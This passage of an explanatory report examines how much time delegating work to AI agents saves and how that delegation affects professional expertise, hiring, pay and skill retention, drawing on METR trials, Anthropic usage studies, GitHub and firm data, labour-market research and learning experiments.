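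Retrying helps only if the agent's success rate is above the same break-even rate, because each attempt needs another review. GPT-4o was below that rate, so retrying made its result worse. The last column also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, but agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, as the low success rate of second attempts in Upwork's study suggests.

Newer models save more time by the same calculation. At GPT-5.2 Pro's 60 percent win rate and the same review time, the total falls to about 271 minutes, which is 1.5 times faster than working alone. Even a perfect agent would be only 3.7 times faster if every deliverable still needed 109 minutes of review, so further gains would have to come from quicker or less frequent checking.

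Several of the assumptions understate the time that delegation saves. Experts rated many of GPT-5's losing deliverables as acceptable, so a professional could often repair one instead of starting again. If repairs took a quarter of the original working time, delegating to GPT-5 would be about 2.3 times faster than working unaided. The calculation also leaves out the time firms spend reviewing people's work. Adding 109 minutes of review to the professional's time lowers the break-even rate to 21 percent.

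These times are uncertain. Professionals estimated their own working times, and another table in the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same set of tasks. Using that average would lower the break-even rate to 19 percent. A professional whose name will be on the work might also check it more carefully than graders comparing deliverables for a study, though Patwardhan and colleagues expect review to get faster as people get used to a task.

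### Errors that get past the review

The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure, but people often catch only about half. Careless review makes delegation look faster because the reviewer redoes less work.

Suppose an agent succeeds 60 percent of the time on tasks with GDPval's average times. A reviewer who catches every failure spends 271 minutes per task, including rework. A reviewer who catches half of them spends only 190 minutes, but one deliverable in five goes out with a failure in it. If c is the share of failures she catches and L is the average cost of a missed one, measured in minutes of work, delegation costs

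R + (1 − p)cH + (1 − p)(1 − c)L

The second reviewer saves 214 minutes per task before counting the missed failures. Delegation loses time overall if each missed failure creates more than about 18 hours of work on average. That limit rises to about 22 hours if her own work would have had the same kind of failure in 5 percent of tasks.

The person who delegates a task to an agent may not be the one who checks and repairs the result. An analyst who sends out an agent's report unchecked saves time even if three colleagues then spend an afternoon correcting it, so a firm that asks only the analyst will overestimate the time saved.

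### Nineteen percent slower, but it felt faster

Between February and June 2025, METR ran the best-known trial of how AI affects working time. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks from their own work, most of which would take an hour or two. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

Developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), as METR restates in its follow-up. They believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, but developers thought it took about 80.

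The slowdown result is out of date because the tools in the trial were far weaker than today's. The participants also knew their projects well, which lowers H in the formula and makes delegation harder to justify. The gap between perceived and measured speed still matters, because most people who judge whether an agent saves them time rely on their impressions. A firm could run the same comparison on its own work by randomly assigning some tasks to an agent and recording the total time, including review.

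### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new developers took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result rules out a slowdown.

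METR judged these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More developers declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

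If developers withhold tasks from a trial, its results can leave out most of the time AI saves. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that and eight others that take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the time from 56 hours to 19.2, or by 66 percent. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the measured saving is 5 percent.

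METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say by how much. Agents also made time harder to record because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could evidently predict where AI would help more, which supports METR's concern that the withheld tasks were those with the most to gain.

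A newer design avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training program. METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The trial counts people's time rather than the model's, which is the right measure for delegation. But it covers only one task, and because it compares two models, it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

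### Saving time on work nobody needed

Records of real use show larger savings than the trials do. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same successful work without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff spent. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the person. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, a way of working that METR's earlier trials were not designed to measure.

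METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. The estimates count a person as working only in ten-minute periods when they typed a message, so someone who read the agent's code for half an hour without typing might appear to have spent no time on it. People also choose agents for tasks where they expect AI to help, and for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a small sample from one employee, work that would otherwise have been skipped made up about 47 percent of the time the tasks were estimated to take without AI. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its estimates for Codex, since engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

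Time saved on optional work is worth less than it seems. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day between documents and code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour at first, and AI then halves the time for a code change.

| | Work | Time without AI | Time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 documents, 4 code changes | 8 hours | 6 hours | 1.33 |
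| New tasks | 4 documents, 8 code changes | 12 hours | 8 hours | 1.5 |

If the engineer chooses tasks sensibly, the increase in value lies somewhere between these two figures. The speedup on the old tasks is an underestimate because the engineer can now do more of the work that AI makes faster. Using the new tasks overstates the gain, since the engineer would never have spent 12 hours on that list without AI. If AI made code changes five times faster, and each had taken five hours before, the two speedups would be 1.67 and 3.0, so the choice of tasks would matter much more.

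METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times faster with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

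The median respondent would also have given up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR calls this weak evidence, but together with the developers who refused to work without AI, it suggests that people value the tools for benefits that time measurements might miss, such as less tedious work.

### Trials outside software

Most field studies of other occupations tested chatbots rather than agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reviews research on coding, customer support, law, consulting, writing and general office work, including a 2025 study by Dillon and colleagues. Most of the studies it covers found productivity gains of about 15 to 50 percent. Like chatbot users, the law students who worked faster with AI research tools stayed involved in the work.

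These gains don't carry over directly to delegation. Someone who drafts a letter with a chatbot reads and corrects it while writing, so the measured time already includes checking. An agent does more of the work itself and the person reviews it afterward, which could make the saving larger or smaller. Even in software, Demirer and colleagues describe the evidence on agents as limited and mixed, with results ranging from the 19 percent slowdown METR found to gains of 35 to 40 percent.

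### Much more code, slightly more software

Speeding up one task leads to more finished work only if the later steps can handle the extra output. Suppose a software feature takes ten days: four to write, two to review and four to plan, test and release. If an agent makes writing four times faster, the feature takes seven days rather than two and a half. If the agent's code also takes twice as long to review, the feature takes nine.

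Demirer and colleagues measured this effect with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from one year earlier. The figures below are for people who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work on their own.

| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
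|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage, which suggests that human work such as review and release limits the final output. The researchers estimate that extra AI-written code is a poor substitute for the human effort the next stage needs. Across four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps overall since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

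Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them just as they started a busy project. Demirer and colleagues matched them with people who had been equally active and found no difference in trends before adoption, which makes such timing less likely. Their data also leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests. Completed work items rose only slightly. The increase was not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. They also found no sign that the items had become larger, a change that could have hidden a real gain in output.

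They trace the shortfall to code review, where reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the changes needed revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. *Augmentation with Dilution* (2026) found that review depth increased 5.3 percent in open-source projects and concluded that agents shift work from writing code to reviewing it.

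Extra review time can reduce output. Suppose a team's reviewers can check 20 changes a week, and agents raise the number submitted from 20 to 30. The team still completes only 20 a week, and the other ten wait for review. If each change also takes 11.8 percent longer to review, the team completes about 18.

A firm can respond by moving people from writing to reviewing, or by automating some of the checks. The results so far may therefore be weak partly because some firms bought agents before reorganising the work around them.

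Anthropic may keep more of the gain from delegation. It reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives a central estimate that this increase multiplies research output by about 2.5. In the simplest model, output is multiplied by M^b, where M is the factor by which code increased and b is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. With M = 8 and b = 0.5, output rises 2.8 times. Kwa's central estimate is lower because it allows for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than important code.

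Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. His calculation treats new code as equal to old code, but developers in the 2025 trial wrote more lines for their tasks when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is wordier by a similar amount, his estimate falls to around two.

METR has since examined Anthropic's research directly and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the estimate. Anthropic's staff are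 unusually skilled with agents and build the tools they use, so other firms shouldn't expect the same result.

### Counting failures in an economy-wide estimate

Estimates for the whole economy depend on the same quantities. In 2025, Anthropic's Tamkin and McCrory estimated that Claude could raise overall productivity by about 17 percent. As METR explains, they found regular use of Claude for tasks that account for about 11 percent of wages, and estimated that Claude cut the time for those tasks by 80 percent, a fivefold speedup. They then used a standard economic formula to calculate the productivity gain as 0.11 × ln(5).

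METR thinks this estimate is probably too high. Claude may translate a particular paragraph five times faster than a person without speeding up all of a translator's work by the same factor, because people bring Claude the tasks that suit it best. The conversations also don't show how long users spent checking the answers.

In its January 2026 report, Anthropic began measuring how often Claude succeeds, and presented the results as a basis for revising its economic estimates. For illustration, a one-hour task takes 12 minutes with Claude if it succeeds. If it fails one time in three and the user then does the task by hand, the average rises to 32 minutes. The same formula then gives 0.11 × ln(60/32), or about 7 percent instead of 17. The correction would be larger for long tasks, where a success saves the most time, because Claude succeeds less often on them.

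## Does delegation make professional expertise more or less valuable?

People who know a subject appear to get better work out of agents, but employers don't yet pay noticeably more for that knowledge. US employment of young workers has fallen behind in occupations where AI can do much of the work, and economists disagree about how much of the gap AI has caused. Employees' pay has barely changed, while freelancers in those occupations earn slightly less.

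### Competing with an expert or helping one

An agent that writes contract memos could make legal expertise less valuable by supplying it cheaply. A client who used to pay a lawyer $2,000 for a memo has less reason to do so if an agent can write a similar one for $10. But someone still has to instruct the agent, notice if the memo omits a termination right, and take responsibility for the advice. If that work requires a good lawyer, and she can now supervise ten memos a week instead of writing two, her time may become more valuable.

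In *Expertise*, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) propose a way to predict which effect will be stronger. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that the same worker has to perform. Some tasks need training, and almost anyone could do the others. If a machine takes over the easier tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it takes over the harder tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

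Their main example compares two occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018:

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Filing, arithmetic and basic bookkeeping | Tracking stock and working out prices |
| Work that remained | Solving problems and reconciling complex accounts | Counting and stocking goods |
| Typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Rose from $13.07 to $18.17 (39%) | Fell from $14.30 to $12.43 (13%) |
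| Number of workers | Fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million (32%) | Rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million (175%) |

Computers took over routine work in both occupations, but this was the easier part of the job for accounting clerks and the harder part for inventory clerks. A forecast based only on how much of each job a computer could do would have missed this difference.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured how much expertise a task requires by how specialised the words in its official description are. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they report that wages rose by 18 percent when an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations).

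The number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because each clerk could do more with a computer and firms needed fewer of them, as Autor and Thompson acknowledge. The rise in average pay doesn't mean that every clerk got a raise, since the least skilled may have left the occupation.

The same task can be expert work in one job and routine in another. Autor and Thompson give the example of basic coding, a specialised skill for a junior developer but routine for a senior engineer. Similarly, a first draft of a contract memo may be the hardest thing a new associate does, while a partner treats it as preparation for giving advice. An agent that drafts well could therefore make the partner's expertise more valuable and the associate's less.

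This prediction depends on people keeping the harder tasks. Earlier software could follow only rules that programmers had written down, so it could not do work that experts do by feel. AI can learn such work from examples, so Autor and Thompson also consider a future in which machines leave human expertise with little economic value.

### Knowing the subject or knowing how to code

An Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions suggests that people who understand a task get more from an agent. Anthropic used a model to read each transcript and rate the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they mostly corrected Claude or Claude mostly corrected them.

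The rating reflects a person's expertise in the specific task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and can spot the case it gets wrong.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
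|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success in sessions that ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Troubled sessions abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Verified success requires firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit approval. Anthropic adjusted these rates for the kind of work, its estimated value, the subject, the month, and whether the user had a software job.

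Most of the benefit comes from basic competence. Verified success rises by 13 percentage points between novice and intermediate users, and by no more than about five points between intermediate and expert users. If the same were true of other work, an employer hiring someone to direct agents would have good reason to pay for competence but less to pay extra for mastery. But the study measures whether users achieved what they set out to do, and an expert may set out to do something more useful.

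A background in software made little difference to success rates. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers slightly outperformed it. People outside software who choose Claude Code may be unusually technical or bring easier tasks, so the advantage of a programming background could be larger than these figures suggest.

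The records are consistent with delegation making some expertise less valuable and some more valuable. Claude Code reduces the need to know how to program, which could lower the value of that skill, but it also lets people who understand the problem do technical work they previously had to give to someone else.

### Two ratings from one transcript

The link between expertise and success may be partly an artefact, because Anthropic's classifiers rate both from the same transcript. For example, asking Claude to run tests can make a user look more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as evidence of success.

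Suppose two groups of users know equally much about their tasks, and each gets working code in 40 of 100 sessions. The careful group asks for tests in 75 percent of sessions and the hurried group in 35 percent. If testing is equally common in successful and failed sessions, the careful group has 30 verified successes and the hurried group has 14. This difference comes entirely from how often they test, yet it is about as large as the published gap between intermediate users and novices.

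A session that goes badly can also make the user look inexperienced. If a reasonable plan fails for an obscure technical reason and Claude has to correct it, the classifier may rate the user's expertise lower because of the correction. The low rating would then be a result of the failure rather than an explanation for it.

Experienced users also do better on the looser measure of success, which doesn't require tests or approval, so testing habits are less likely to explain the whole gap. But a model also judges this measure from the same transcript, and it may rate the work as more successful when the user sounds confident. Anthropic's adjustments for the type and value of the work don't correct for this possible bias.

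The existing study is good evidence that sessions with expert-looking instructions tend to end well, but weaker evidence that expertise causes the success. A causal link is still plausible, since omissions are hard to spot without knowing the subject. A better study would test people's knowledge before they started and have someone grade the finished product without seeing the conversation.

### What people expect for their skills and jobs

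In a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026 and linked to usage records, 57 percent of about 9,700 regular Claude users said AI was making their own skills more valuable. The share was higher among people who handed Claude whole tasks more often.

Respondents were less confident about their junior colleagues' job security than about their own. Only 10 percent thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of job loss above 60 percent. The question covered job loss for any reason, and only 38 percent of those who thought they would probably lose their own job attributed that forecast to AI.

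The respondents aren't representative of workers. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but people chose whether to reply, and the company dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period it studied. People in computing made up about 30 percent of respondents, compared with 4 percent of US employment, and only 12 percent of respondents were women. People who had lost work to AI or given up on Claude would be less likely to be included. Enthusiasm could also explain why heavy delegators were more optimistic, although the result barely changed when Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude.

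People may also misjudge the market value of their skills because they see their own output but not everyone else's. Suppose a consultant writes 10 reports a month at $500 each, and an agent lets her write 20. If the price stays the same, her monthly income doubles from $5,000 to $10,000. If her competitors also use agents and the price falls to $200, she earns $4,000, which is less than she made before using the agent.

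Young mathematicians are much more pessimistic. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) describes a questionnaire that three MIT graduate students wrote for their department. It spread to nearly 60 institutions and drew 268 anonymous replies from graduate students and postdocs. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70 percent of respondents had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics since mid-July, while 9 percent had become more likely. Seventy-six percent thought AI would make it harder to get a tenured job, and 77 percent felt less motivated to do research.

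Worried people may have been more likely to answer the questionnaire and pass it on. The researchers also asked whether the chance of staying had gone up or down, so a fall from 90 to 85 percent could count the same as a fall from 90 to 10. The survey therefore doesn't show how many people will leave, though it does show alarm in a field where AI has begun to do the expert part of the work. The researchers collected the answers before the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

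### Fewer young people hired

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US data from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other occupations.

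The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of economy-wide job loss. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also distinguished knowledge learned from books and written procedures from knowledge gained through practice. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on written knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on practice. This is consistent with AI replacing much of what a beginner knows but less of what an expert knows.

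The pattern resembles what happened to accounting clerks, if junior and senior staff count as one occupation. AI takes over the easier work, and fewer people qualify for what remains. However, accounting clerks' pay rose, while base pay in the ADP data has hardly moved.

The researchers describe these results as patterns rather than estimates of what AI has caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept growing well after interest rates peaked.

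A study of individual firms also points to weaker demand for beginners. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the résumés of 65 million workers and counts a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters declined relative to other firms. Adopters may differ in other ways, for example by reorganising their whole workforce at the same time.

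### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Two regional Federal Reserve banks have reached different conclusions from similar data. Both used Anthropic's measure of exposure to AI and online job advertisements collected by Lightcast.

In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a Dallas Fed study of Texas, Dodini and Smith compared occupations within the same industry that differed by 10 percentage points in the share of their tasks that AI could automate. By early 2025, postings for the more exposed occupations had fallen about 8 percent relative to the others. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced total online job postings in Texas by 2.6 percent in 2025, and found similar effects of exposure across the country.

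The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) tracked national job postings from 2018. Postings in occupations exposed to AI declined, but the decline began before ChatGPT's release, did not clearly speed up afterward, and levelled off after 2023. Junior and senior postings in highly exposed occupations moved roughly in parallel.

A decline that began before ChatGPT's release can easily look like an effect of AI. Suppose postings for an exposed occupation, relative to others, fall steadily from 100 in 2021 to 95, 90 and 85 in the next three years. The average for 2023–24 is about 10 percent lower than for 2021–22, although the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT came out near the end of 2022. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found a similar pattern for junior jobs. Junior postings in exposed occupations fell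 considerably more than senior ones after the release, but the gap had opened in 2021–22, and differences in exposure to remote work accounted for it.

Broader comparisons also show little effect. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) found no reduction in job postings at firms or in industries that had adopted more AI. The paper looked at total postings, so it could have missed a fall in some occupations offset by a rise in others. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

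Total job postings can hide opposite changes in different kinds of work. *Enhance or Eliminate?* describes a study by Chen, Srinivasan and Zakerinia of nearly all US job postings from 2019 to March 2025. Postings fell by 13 percent for jobs that AI could largely automate and rose by 20 percent for jobs in which people were likely to work with it. The researchers' own summary, *Displacement or Complementarity?* (Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan, 2025), reports that skill requirements fell in the first group and rose in the second.

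This result only partly fits Autor and Thompson's account. In their account, lower skill requirements let more people into an occupation, as happened with inventory clerks, but here employers wanted fewer workers and less skill. The loss of tasks may have reduced demand for workers in the automatable jobs by more than the lower requirements expanded employment in them. Postings also measure employers' demand for workers, not how many people end up in the job.

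Employers can also change a job without changing how many people they hire for it. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) analysed the tasks in 9.4 million job advertisements. From the third quarter of 2023, the average advertised job contained less work that AI could do. Shifts in which jobs employers advertised explained 52 percent of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs explained 39.5 percent. Both kinds of change contributed to the decline among junior jobs. A graduate may therefore find the same job title advertised with different tasks.

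### Agents rather than chatbots

Most of these studies cover AI in general, and much of their data comes from before agents were common. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of agents. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of AI models, to measure weekly growth in agent use. They then measured how closely each listed US company's share price moved with that growth, after adjusting for overall market movements.

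Companies more exposed to agents, meaning their shares moved more closely with agent use, later had slower growth in job postings. One standard deviation more exposure predicted 2.11 percent lower growth over six months and 3.20 percent over nine. The six-month figure was 4.73 percent when exposure was measured just before the release of Claude Code 2.0 in late September 2025. The effect was clear for non-senior jobs, at 4.54 percent, but not statistically significant for senior ones. Postings that asked for experience with AI tools hardly changed.

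A share price reflects what investors expect, not whether a company uses agents. Investors might have foreseen weaker business at some of these companies, and weaker business would also reduce hiring. Borri and colleagues found no such gap before the release, which counts against that explanation. But postings at the more exposed companies were already weaker in October, when agents' share of OpenRouter tokens had risen only from 8.5 to 10.3 percent. Some employers may have cut hiring in anticipation, but the timing makes it unlikely that agents had already taken over much of the work.

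### Pay has changed less than hiring

Evidence on employees' pay shows little effect so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted mainly through employment rather than base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. Borri and colleagues found no decline in advertised wages. A Federal Reserve (2026) review cites a 2024 study by Hartley and colleagues that found wage gains in exposed occupations but little or no effect on the number of jobs.

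Average pay can rise when employers stop hiring beginners, even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose a firm has five juniors who earn $60,000 and five seniors who earn $140,000, for an average of $100,000. If it keeps all five seniors but has only two juniors, the average rises to about $117,000. Higher average pay in an occupation is therefore weak evidence that its expertise has become more valuable.

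The Danish evidence is more precise. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. Their paper *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* rules out effects larger than 2 percent on either measure two years after ChatGPT's launch, although many employers had reorganised tasks. Another version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same for early-career jobs and for occupations with flexible pay, so rigid wages probably don't explain the result. But the data cover only chatbots, and delegating whole assignments to agents could have a larger effect.

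Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in occupations more exposed to AI had 2 percent fewer contracts and 5 percent lower earnings after new AI software came out in 2022. That works out to roughly 3 percent less per contract. The losses were largest among experienced freelancers who offered higher-priced, higher-quality work.

Experience therefore seems to protect employees better than freelancers, possibly because a freelancer often sells a finished deliverable, which a client can compare directly with an AI's version, while a senior employee also decides what work to do and checks what others produce. By this reasoning, a lawyer who sells memos is more exposed than one who advises on the deal. But none of these studies measures what law firms or consultancies charge, so it is unclear whether clients now pay less for delegated professional work.

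## Do professionals who delegate keep their skills?

In experiments lasting about an hour, people who let AI do an unfamiliar task learned less than people who did it themselves. People who used AI to understand the task learned about as much as those without it. There is little evidence on experienced professionals. In Poland, endoscopists found fewer growths when working without AI after they had begun using it, but a Norwegian trial found no lasting loss.

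### Why delegation could weaken checking

A lawyer who checks an agent's memo on a contract can spot a missing termination right only if she knows what such contracts usually contain. She learned this by reading hundreds of them as an associate. If agents do that reading, today's associates get less practice and may be worse at checking when they take over from her.

In the earlier example, a lawyer who caught 70 percent of the flaws let six flawed memos in 100 reach clients. A successor who caught only 40 percent would let 12 through. If the agent also made half as many serious mistakes, that number would fall back to six. Declining skill therefore makes the final work worse only if it outpaces the improvement in agents.

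Losing a skill is different from never acquiring it, which Ke and colleagues (2026) call "never-skilling" in a paper on medical education. A partner who has stopped reading contracts may recover the skill quickly with practice, while an associate who never learned it would have to learn it for the first time. Researchers can detect a loss by testing the same people before and after they start using AI. To find out what beginners fail to learn, they have to compare beginners who use AI with beginners who don't.

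### Learning a new programming tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two small tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Half of the participants could use a chat assistant that was able to write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

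The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that anyone reviewing an agent's work needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

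The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
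| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people who relied on AI for coding or debugging averaged 33 percent on the quiz. The 12 who asked for explanations averaged 69 percent, about the same as people without AI.

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. A programmer who was keen to learn would probably have asked more questions and also done better on the quiz. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning.

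Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because users spend less time thinking about what to ask. The four participants who had AI write everything came closest to using an agent. They finished about five minutes faster than people without AI but scored 28 points lower. Shen and Tamkin also cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which non-technical consultants could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it.

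### When the help stops

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some could use GPT-5 while they worked on fractions or reading questions, and it would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

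| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed many weak participants from the group without AI but few from the group with AI, because AI could solve the problems for them. When they instead screened people with a test beforehand, the gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

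In that second experiment, people who mainly asked AI for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who never had AI. The two groups of AI users had done about equally well on the earlier test, so ability is less likely to explain the gap. But they may have differed in how much they wanted to learn.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of work, so the effect could fade within hours or grow with months of use. The results on giving up are also less relevant to paid work, because participants lost nothing by skipping a problem, while a lawyer can't skip a client's question so easily.

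### Law students who did better after using AI

In April 2026, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota published an experiment with the opposite result. About 100 second- and third-year law students worked through one assignment in four stages. A randomly chosen group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first and last stages, and the control group used it only in the last.

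| Stage | Time limit | AI group | Control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the law from five sources | 75 minutes | AI | No AI | The AI group's work was 50 to 70% better |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI | Earlier AI use did not reduce comprehension |
| Apply the law to a client's problem | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI | The AI group did better |
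| Revise the memo from the previous stage | 20 minutes | AI | AI | Weaker memos often improved, and some stronger ones got worse |

The size of the first improvement comes from the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The time limits come from Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study.

The researchers had predicted that students who used AI first would do worse once they lost it, but those students did better than the others. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says this happened because AI helped them understand the law. The AI group's later advantage disappears when the analysis accounts for the quality of each student's summary.

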